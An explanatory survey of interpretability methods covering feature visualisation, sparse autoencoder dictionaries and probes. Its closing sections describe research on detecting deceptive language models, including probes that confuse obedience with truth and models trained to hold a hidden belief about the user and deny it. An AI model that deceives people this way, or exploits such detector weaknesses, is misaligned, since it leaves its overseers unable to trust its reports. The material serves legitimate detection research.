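The theorems assume favourable conditions for feature visualisation, in which the search works perfectly and finds both the input with the highest activation and the input with the lowest, along with their activations. Every input value and the unit's activation f(x) lie between 0 and 1. The viewer may use any rule to predict f(x) for new inputs from the two inputs found and their activations.

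One rule always works to some extent, which is to predict the midpoint between the highest and lowest activations. Its error is never more than half the range:

|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

The main theorem states that, for any unit and any rule for predicting a unit's output from its visualisation, there is a unit with exactly the same visualisation for which the rule's largest error is at least half the output range. No rule can therefore guarantee a smaller error, even if the viewer knows that the unit is part of a trained neural network.

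Two units can have the same visualisations but respond differently to other inputs. Suppose the input x is how furry a patch is, from 0 to 1. The activations of units A and B both rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, but for a moderately furry patch (x = 0.5), A's is 0.1 and B's is 0.9. Both units' visualisations show the same very furry patch for the highest activation and the same bald patch for the lowest. Any single prediction from these visualisations for the moderately furry patch is therefore wrong by at least 0.4 for one of the units. Moving the two values closer to 0 and 1 brings this error as close to 0.5 as we like.

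A second theorem concerns an easier question, whether the activation for a new input is nearer the maximum or the minimum. The viewer needs to know a lot about the unit even for that:

| What the viewer knows about f | Can the visualisation guarantee an answer? |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is part of a trained neural network | No |
| It consists of straight pieces, or never changes direction, or is convex (bowl-shaped) | No |
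| It changes no faster than a known rate | Only if the rate is small |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No |
| It is a straight line in one input, or constant | Yes |

The result for weighted sums is surprising because the earlier unit with weights (3, 4) had an optimised input of (0.6, 0.8), which reveals the weights up to a scale factor. That search kept the input at length 1. Here each input value can reach 1 independently of the others, so the best input is a corner, and many different sets of weights have the same best corner. For example, 0.9x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₂) and 0.1x₁ + 0.9(1 − x₂) are both highest at (1, 0) and lowest at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) the first is 0.9 and the second is 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the search could make it possible to recover such units. The restrictions that make pictures look better could therefore also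 make them more informative, at least for very simple units.

### Worst cases and typical units

One could object that a guarantee is too much to ask for. The theorems show that misleading units are possible, not that training produces many of them. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. To find out how common such units are, we would need to know what kinds of function training tends to produce, which is a large open problem.

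The human experiments provide some evidence. The 82% accuracy means that for most of the units tested, people's guesses from the pictures were at least right about extreme photographs. A viewer who guesses well for these units must guess badly for some other possible units, but those may rarely occur. The near-chance results at the 99th percentile are less reassuring, because they cover the middle range, where units A and B differ.

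The theorems also can't explain why photographs are better references than synthetic images. The proof extends to a handful of top-activating photographs, because two units can share their top ten photographs and still respond differently to the rest. The advantage of photographs must have another cause, perhaps that the network processes synthetic images along different paths.

Another reply is that some networks may be closer to the favourable rows of the table. If a unit's activation changes slowly as the input changes, inputs near the optimised image must produce nearly the same activation. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples tend to have this property. In the 2023 experiments, synthetic images were significantly more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained this way than for the ordinary one, but photographs were still far more helpful than synthetic images for both.

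Geirhos and colleagues looked for a similar pattern among 84 units of InceptionV1. They started the search from a strongly activating photograph and measured the angle by which the gradient turned between the first steps. Units with smaller angles, which behave more like weighted sums, were somewhat easier for people to interpret (a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the human score). But the measured straightness of the whole search path was unrelated to the human scores, so the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

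### Using a picture as a hypothesis

They advise using feature visualisation to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it, and combining it with real examples from a dataset. This fits the evidence well. Visualisations are right about most units' extreme inputs, which makes them a decent source of ideas, but they can't be relied on for any particular unit.

Suppose an optimised image suggests that a unit detects fur. Treating the image as a hypothesis rather than an explanation means testing the label "fur" before accepting it. A researcher would collect new photographs of thick fur, thin fur, bald animals and furry-looking carpets, predict the order of their activations, and then run them through the network. The photographs should include moderate cases, because people's predictions failed on those. If the carpets activate the unit as much as the animals do, the label should probably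 be "furry texture". If thin fur has no effect, the unit is more like unit A than unit B.

Measuring these activations costs almost nothing, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units on people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

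## Sparse dictionaries and maps of learned features

A researcher who wants to visualise or test a unit or direction must first choose one. Units are easy to list, but many respond to unrelated things. In the small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Directions can be more specific, but even a layer of two units has infinitely many, one for every angle, and nothing indicates which ones are meaningful.

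Bricken and colleagues tried to train networks whose units each have a single meaning by letting very few units be active at once, but concluded that this doesn't work for language models. They explain why with a toy case in which four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next token. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off. If it is on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 = 0.82. If it is on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 = 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues therefore trained the network without this constraint and learned a set of directions from its hidden states afterwards.

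### Encoder, decoder and sparsity

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds hidden states from a large dictionary of directions. Its encoder turns a hidden state x into a list of activations, one per dictionary entry:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

W, b and c are learned numbers, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions d, each of length 1, in proportion to those activations:

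x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Apart from b, this is the sum in the linear representation hypothesis. Training adjusts all the learned numbers, including the directions, to minimise the average over many hidden states of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for activity. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has units, so without the penalty there would be countless ways to rebuild the same hidden state. Some newer versions replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active entries. TopK keeps the k largest activations for each hidden state and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit as an average across a batch, so some hidden states can use more entries than others. Researchers usually call the entries features, although an entry may not match any property that people would recognise.

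Suppose that a hidden state has two numbers and that there are three features, with Korean text along (1, 0), citations along (0.6, 0.8) and web requests along (−0.8, 0.6). If each occurs alone at strength 5, a TopK autoencoder with k = 1 and these three directions works like this:

| Text | Hidden state | Dot products with the three directions | Sparse code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean text | (5, 0) | 5, 3, −4 | 5, 0, 0 |
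| Citation | (3, 4) | 3, 5, 0 | 0, 5, 0 |
| Web request | (−4, 3) | −4, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 5 |

The units are misleading because unit 1 is positive for both Korean text and citations, and unit 2 is positive for both citations and web requests. Knowing the right directions isn't quite enough to separate the three, since the hidden state for Korean text has a dot product of 3 with the direction for citations. Keeping only the largest dot product for each hidden state removes this interference, and the decoder then rebuilds all three hidden states exactly.

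Training would find the true directions because both kinds of sparsity favour them over a dictionary that just follows the units, with entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). With one active entry, that dictionary can only reconstruct the citation as (0, 4) and the web request as (−4, 0), a squared error of 9 each. If we use the penalty instead of the limit, it can reconstruct the citation exactly, but with a total activation of 3 + 4 = 7 instead of 5.

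The method fails when features occur together more often than the sparsity assumption allows. For example, when a hidden state contains both Korean text and a web request, their vectors add up to (1, 3). The sum has its largest dot product, 3, with the vector for citations, although the text contains no citation.

Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion hidden states from a layer of 512 neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 entries, and the team studied one with 4,096 most closely. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their three dictionaries had 1, 4 and 34 million entries, according to ckodser's summary of the paper. Willison's blog post on the paper highlights entries for sycophantic praise and for sarcastic praise. The best-known entry is for the Golden Gate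 Bridge. When Anthropic raised that entry's activation, the chatbot mentioned the bridge in all its answers.

### How entries get labels

Nobody can label millions of entries by hand. Steven Bills and colleagues automated labelling for ordinary neurons in 2023, and most later work follows their approach. One language model reads texts that activate a neuron and writes a description. A second model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on new text, and the description's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) notes that this method takes a lot of compute. Researchers therefore now mostly ask the second model simpler yes-or-no questions.

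In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts that most strongly activate an entry and asked for a short description. They then gave a separate copy of the model the description and 100 texts, 50 that activate the entry to varying degrees and 50 that don't, and asked it to tell them apart. If it classifies 90 texts correctly, the description scores 0.9. Including weaker activations makes this a better test than using the top examples alone.

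However, the test texts normally come from the same collection as the texts behind the label. This matters because, as Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021, the top sentences for a neuron or direction in the language model BERT could suggest one clear concept in one dataset and a different one in another. They called this an interpretability illusion. Unit 1 in the example above would likewise look like a citation detector in a collection of English papers, and like a Korean detector if Korean text were added.

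Dictionary entries have this problem too. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined an entry labelled "mentions of living rooms" in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. In English, its AUC, the probability that a random text with the phrase gets a higher score than a random text without it, was 0.99 (0.5 is chance). When they translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the entry did not respond to the French phrase at all. A more accurate label would have been "the English phrase 'living room'".

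Another entry separated places in Italy from places elsewhere with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", perhaps because the texts used to generate it contained many Italian surnames. A search of the labels for "Italy" would have missed this entry.

### From a map of activations to a map of features

Bricken and colleagues also revived the idea of an atlas, using UMAP to place the 4,096 entries of their main dictionary and the 512 entries of a smaller one on a flat map. Entries for related concepts tend to be close together, so a reader can start from one entry and explore its neighbours. Templeton and colleagues offered similar maps of the neighbourhoods of selected features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Neuronpedia, a public website, now has a page for each entry in many dictionaries, showing the texts that most activate the entry and the output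 tokens it promotes and suppresses.

A map of this kind looks like an activation atlas, but each point represents a single direction instead of a whole hidden state. A passage containing both a citation and a web request would have one place in an atlas, probably between the regions for citations and web requests, but it would activate two features that might be far apart on a feature map.

The feature map gives a part shared by two distant atlas cells its own point, while the atlas can't show that the cells have it in common. A common feature also takes up no more space than a rare one, whereas an atlas gives more cells to whatever occurs often. But the feature map loses information about which features occur together. It doesn't show that fur and grass often occur in the same photograph, or that some pair of features never does.

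Distances on a feature map need as much caution as distances in an activation atlas. The map also has a source of error that an atlas lacks, because it starts from directions that a second network learned rather than from hidden states that the network under study produced. A different dictionary would therefore give a different map.

### Dictionaries for vision models

The same autoencoders work on the hidden states of image networks, but labels are harder to write than for language networks, where an entry's top texts at least contain words. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* that if the top images for an entry all contain dogs, the entry might represent dogs in general, a breed, or something the dogs are doing. Researchers usually illustrate a visual entry with its top images and heatmaps of the patches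 where it is active, and sometimes add an optimised image.

CLIP represents images and text in a common space, so *Discover-then-Name* (2024) can name dictionary entries automatically by comparing them with CLIP's representations of words from a large vocabulary. The name doesn't identify which part of the picture the entry responds to. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) note in *Beyond Semantics* that an entry called "dog" might respond to the whole animal or only to fur.

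They measure this by cutting two crops from an image, one shifted diagonally by a single patch, and comparing an entry's heatmaps over the area that both crops contain. The pixels there are identical, so an entry that depends only on local texture should be active in the same places in both. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two heatmaps (the average distance activation must move to turn one into the other) divided by the diagonal of the shared area. If all the activation moves 3 patches on a 13 by 13 grid, the score is 3/(13√2) = 0.16. Entries with low scores carried fine spatial detail, while those with high scores carried information about the whole scene. The heatmap of a high-scoring entry is therefore a poor guide to what the entry represents, because the active patches may have little to do with it.

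Kravets and colleagues reused the labels of a text dictionary so that they didn't have to label visual entries. In the vision-language models they studied, an image encoder turns a picture into tokens, and a projector converts these into a form that a language model can process. While training the projector, they added a penalty for image tokens that the language model's existing text dictionary could not rebuild. They could then look up the text labels of the active entries in Neuronpedia. These labels matched things in the image more than three times as often as without the penalty.

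The image encoder strongly affected whether the labels appeared in the right place. With Gemma 2 2B as the language model, the token that most activated an object's entry lay inside that object's bounding box 93% of the time for DINOv2, which learns from images alone, but only 20% of the time for CLIP. Subtracting and adding dictionary directions at selected patches could also remove an object from the model's description or replace it, for example changing a running dog to a running cat. This is good evidence that the labels are right for these models, but weaker evidence about ordinary vision-language models, whose projectors have had no such training.

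Other studies replace the autoencoder with a transcoder, which uses a sparse dictionary to imitate what an MLP block does to a hidden state instead of rebuilding the state. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained one for each layer of Gemma 3 4B. They illustrate each dictionary entry with the image–text pairs that activate it most strongly and maps of where the image encoder attends, and people then group the entries by hand. Entries that combine a visual pattern with its meaning appeared only in the later layers. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, used transcoders that draw on all earlier layers of CLIP. These typically explained 89–95% of the variance in the outputs they imitated.

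In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) map the history of a single dictionary entry by plotting how detectable it is at each layer and each stage of training. Entries moved between layers mostly early in training, and more often towards earlier layers than later ones. Järve and colleagues treat the entries only as candidate features, because the entries can change from one training run to the next.

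### How dictionary size changes the entries

If a network has a fixed set of features, a large enough dictionary should contain them all, and a larger one should add nothing. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 small and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones.

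Some entries in the larger dictionary were new, and adding them to the smaller one generally improved its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) among the 768 entries of the smallest. One of the 657 responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest entries in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3.

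Other entries mostly repeated what the smaller dictionary already contained, but some broad entries had split into narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues had already seen an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate entries for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters in a larger dictionary.

Leask and colleagues also found the reverse, in which several entries merge into one. They explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. Six entries are enough to represent them, but a blue square activates two. With nine entries, one per combination, it activates only one. If the directions for blue and square are at right angles and both have strength 1, the two entries have a total activation of 2, while a single entry along the diagonal needs √2 ≈ 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore rewards an entry for "blue square" even if the network represents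 colour and shape separately.

Researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary to find out how often its entries combine simpler features. It broke the entry for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many entries probably contain information that their parts don't capture.

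A larger dictionary is therefore not just a more detailed version of a smaller one, and no size gives the definitive list of features. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. The number of points in a region of a feature map partly reflects the size of the dictionary, so three neighbouring points for base64 do not show that the network has three separate features for it.

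### Random networks and random dictionaries

A high label score suggests that an entry has a clear meaning, but does not by itself show that the network learned that meaning. Heap and colleagues found that an untrained network can produce similar scores. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights. The label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained version did noticeably better in the smallest models.

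Dictionaries trained on a random network probably score well because the network still gives each word a consistent list of numbers. If "dog" always produces roughly the same hidden state, a dictionary can contain a direction for "dog", and a language model will label it easily. A control experiment supports this. When Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with fresh random numbers every time the token occurred, the scores fell almost to chance.

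The entries did differ between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely an entry's activation is spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and ln 8 ≈ 2.1 if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained models it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed low. So training does change the entries, but the standard score doesn't reflect this. A label like "the word 'dog'" deserves much less credit than one that covers dogs, puppies and *chiens*, even if both score 0.9.

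Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B in the usual way, and compared them with versions in which the decoder's directions had to stay close to their random starting values (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The restricted versions did almost as well:

| Measure | Ordinary | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
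| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts stay the same.

This result is less damaging to dictionaries than it looks. A similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of freedom, because a direction can be 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Each entry could reach a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58, and editing scores were 0.57–0.62, against 0.72–0.74 for the ordinary version. The encoder could also learn when each entry should be active, which is all a label score measures. Still, the standard measures clearly don't distinguish a dictionary with well-chosen directions from one with fairly poor ones.

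Their experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss. They made hidden states of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. Four types of autoencoder, each with the right number of entries, explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all among the most frequent, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. Good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right directions.

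### Known concepts and unknown ones

If dictionary entries correspond to the concepts a network uses, they should make those concepts easier to detect. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They compared classifiers that use dictionary entries with five standard kinds that use the hidden state directly. For each task, they chose the classifier that did best on validation data, then measured it on new data. Including the dictionary classifiers among the candidates changed the choice in 14 tasks and made the average result slightly worse. The dictionary classifiers also did not help when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong, and they often did worse than the standard ones when the inputs were changed, for example by translation.

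Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak baseline could explain the small advantage that an earlier study found for dictionaries. In their own tests, dictionary classifiers that used every token in a text beat standard classifiers that used only the last token on 19.6% of tasks. When the standard classifiers also had a good way to use every token, that share fell to 8.7%.

Results like these led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give dictionaries a lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025; published as *Position* at ICML 2026) reply that such tests start from a concept somebody has already named. Many other methods exist for that purpose, and the original hidden state contains at least as much information as its reconstruction. They argue that dictionaries are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, because a dictionary supplies thousands of concepts without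 being given one first, as a classifier must be.

One of their examples concerns a language model that writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ends in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, dictionary entries for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active, and the line ended in "rabbit". Interventions confirmed that the model was planning ahead. Few people would have thought to train a classifier for "rabbit" at that point in the text. In earlier work, Movva and colleagues used a dictionary to generate hypotheses about which concepts in news headlines predict how many readers engage with them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models.

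The argument also explains why an unreliable dictionary can still be useful. Once an entry has suggested that headlines about protests attract readers, a researcher can mark the headlines about protests directly and count. The count will show whether the entry missed half of them or had the wrong label. Detection has no such second step, so every miss is an error.

But other methods can also find something unexpected. Kantamneni and colleagues used a dictionary to examine a dataset of human and AI-written text, and the most useful entries responded mainly to punctuation. This revealed that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They made the same discovery with an ordinary classifier by looking at which tokens activated it most. The artificial-data experiment suggests a further limit of dictionaries, since most of the autoencoders found almost only the most common features.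 A dictionary could easily have no entry for a behaviour that appears once in a million texts, which may be exactly what a safety researcher hopes to discover.

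## Probes and what can be decoded from a hidden state

Researchers who already know which property they want to detect don't need a dictionary. They collect inputs with and without the property, record the network's hidden states, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. The classifiers that Kantamneni and colleagues compared with dictionary entries were probes of this kind.

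### How a linear probe works

A linear probe adds up the units with learned weights and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a direction and b is a constant. With more than two categories, the probe has one direction per category and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training changes only w and b, not the network's own weights. It minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average over the training examples of −ln of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct answer. The researcher then measures accuracy on new inputs.

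If the correct answer is y (1 for yes, 0 for no), the gradient of the loss with respect to w is (p − y)h. Each step therefore moves w towards hidden states with the property and away from those without it, giving the most weight to the examples that the probe got most wrong.

We can train a probe for fur on the three patches from the first section: dog's coat at (2, 2, 0), car bonnet at (2, 0, 2) and lawn at (0, 1, 1). With w and b at zero, p is 0.5 for all three. The slopes add up to (0, −0.5, 1.5) for w and 0.5 for b, so a downhill step of size 1 gives w = (0, 0.5, −1.5) and b = −0.5. The probabilities are now 0.62 for the coat, 0.03 for the bonnet and 0.18 for the lawn, so the probe already classifies all three correctly. But the direction (1, 1, −1) also separates the patches, and its cosine similarity with w is only 0.73. An accurate probe therefore gives us one direction that works,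 and there may be many others.

A nonlinear probe has one or more layers of its own between the hidden state and the answer. It can learn rules such as "exactly one of these two units is active", which no linear probe can represent.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached linear probes to many layers of image classifiers. In ResNet-50, a probe for the ImageNet category was wrong 99% of the time on the raw pixels, 94% of the time after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. Later layers put information about the category into a form that a linear classifier can use, although they can't add information about the photograph, because each layer computes its output from its input. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by showing a lion once as a photograph and once as a page of the file's raw bytes. The bytes contain more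 information, but a person can quickly recognise the lion only from the photograph.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning extended probing to relations between words. Their structural probe is a linear transformation trained so that the squared distance between two words' transformed hidden states approximates the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree.

### The information-theoretic objection

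A powerful enough probe could learn grammar from its own training examples, using the hidden states only to find out which words are in the sentence. Its accuracy would then tell us little about the network. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that this worry rests on a false distinction. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and a hidden state R:

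I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the hidden state. If "love" is equally often a noun and a verb, H(T) is 1 bit. If the hidden state determines which it is, H(T | R) is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit.

No probe can have a cross-entropy below H(T | R), so subtracting the probe's cross-entropy from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex, and "the probe learned the task" means the same as "the hidden states contain the information".

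Pimentel and colleagues then prove that if no two sentences produce the same hidden states, the hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, because one could in principle recover the sentence from them. The assumption is mild, since two long lists of real numbers almost never coincide. We therefore know whether the network encodes grammar before anyone trains a probe, and the answer would be the same for most untrained networks.

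The proof is sound, but I(T; R) seems to be the wrong quantity to measure. An encrypted letter contains as much information as the original for anybody who could break the code, but we would still want to know which one is readable. Pimentel and colleagues accept that probing could measure how easy the information is to extract, and they urge researchers to define ease of extraction properly.

They compared hidden states from BERT, a language model, with fastText embeddings, which give a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In theory, BERT's hidden states can't contain less information about parts of speech than the word alone does. Yet the estimated information was higher for BERT than for fastText in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was lower by 4.2% of the total uncertainty. Each estimate came from the best of 50 probes, so even well-tuned probes with limited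 data partly measure how easy the information is to extract. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and to 0.23 with BERT, so a high score for BERT would have meant little without the comparison.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test how much a probe can learn by itself. They give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always be tag 17 and "ran" tag 3, and train the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Because the tags follow no rule, the probe has to memorise one for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

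They used hidden states from ELMo, a language model from 2018, and a real task with 45 parts of speech:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large nonlinear probe can memorise random tags for most words, so it could have reached much of its 97.3% accuracy by memorising each word's usual part of speech. The linear probe is less able to memorise, although it still gets 71.2% of the random tags right.

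Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). On an untrained version of the network, its accuracy was 96.3% and its selectivity 20.6. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer looks hardly better than the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe relies more on the word's identity in the first layer and the untrained network, and more on information computed from context in the second layer.

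Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising words is a normal part of knowing a language, so it is strange to prefer probes that are bad at it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. Its method uses a learned prompt to make the language model do the tagging, and reached 74.48% on a control task. The random tags depend on the word, which hidden states encode, so the network also contributes to that score. In support of controls, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that randomising the labels and randomising the hidden states are equivalent ways to choose a probe, and recommends such a control over cross-entropy alone.

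High selectivity makes one explanation unlikely, which is that the probe memorised a label for each word. Other shortcuts need other controls. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help the model recover the right answer when researchers copy it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. On average, the real probes beat the shuffled version by 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for another, so they detect more than position. (As before, an AUC of 0.5 is chance.)

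### Description length

Selectivity depends on the chosen size and settings of the probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a measure that depends on them much less. Suppose Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe helps, because a label to which it gives probability p takes only −log₂ p bits to send. Bob needs the probe too, so the total number of bits, called the description length, includes those needed to get the probe to him.

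In the online version, Alice sends the first block of labels without any probe. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything so far, and continue. For n labels in K categories, with blocks ending at t₁, t₂ and so on, the length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | hidden state, earlier blocks)

where the sum runs over all labels after the first block.

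Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no labels, split into blocks that end at the 10th, 50th and 100th label. The first ten labels take 10 bits to encode. If a probe trained on those ten gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 90 take 0.152 bits each, which brings the total to 23.7 bits. If the probe is still at chance after ten examples and reaches 0.9 only after 50, the total is 10 + 40 + 7.6 = 57.6 bits. The two probes end up equally accurate, but the first needed far less data. The other version, the variational code, includes the complexity of the probe's weights directly in the total and gives similar results.

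On ELMo's first layer, a large nonlinear probe scored 97.5% on parts of speech and 91.9% on the control task. The description lengths were much further apart, at 85 kilobits for parts of speech and 470 for the control task. On the plain word embeddings below that layer, the probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3% against 93.7%), but the control task still had the longer description, at 267 kilobits against 163. Accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of ten probe settings on these embeddings, but description length was never shorter for the control task.

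A short description shows that the link between hidden states and labels is regular enough to learn from few examples or with a simple rule. It doesn't show that the network learned this regularity during training, so researchers still need an untrained network for comparison. On a larger dataset, when Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random ones, the description of the part-of-speech labels grew by only about a third, from 209 to 273 kilobits.

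### What truth and deception labels track

Linguists can label parts of speech by reading the sentence, but lies are much harder to label because a false statement might instead be a mistake or a line in a play. If the labels correlate with a property other than deception, a probe can learn that property instead, and none of the measures above would reveal this.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained the best-known deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They put true statements of fact after instructions to be honest or dishonest, using each statement in both conditions, and trained a linear probe to tell the hidden states apart. The probe reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception that was not in its training data. But because the statements are the same in both conditions, the labels show only which instruction preceded each statement,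 and that instruction might change many things besides honesty.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such confounders in eight earlier probes. They had three language models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the easy version, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe could classify every answer correctly just by recognising the prompt. In the hard version, the true and false answers both follow the character's prompt.

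A further test separates truth from obedience. The model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. These are some of the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data | Characters, easy | Characters, hard | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
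| Characters with a motive to be honest or to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies in the same conversation | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Facts, plus true answers that break instructions | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first row is a probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The first four probes score well below 0.5 on the obedience test, so they usually rate the false but obedient answer as more truthful. The last row is the new probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained. Its improvement on the characters is more informative than its perfect score on the obedience test, because its training data included cases in which truth and obedience conflict. Other confounders probably remain, since on a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar tests but scored only 0.17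 on the hard version of the characters.

### How far deception probes transfer

Safety researchers mainly want to catch models that learned to deceive during training, not models that were told to. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide something and deny it. One kind treats the user as a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending, but it denies knowing the user's gender. Its written reasoning mentions the belief that the user is a woman, which is decent evidence that the denial is a lie.

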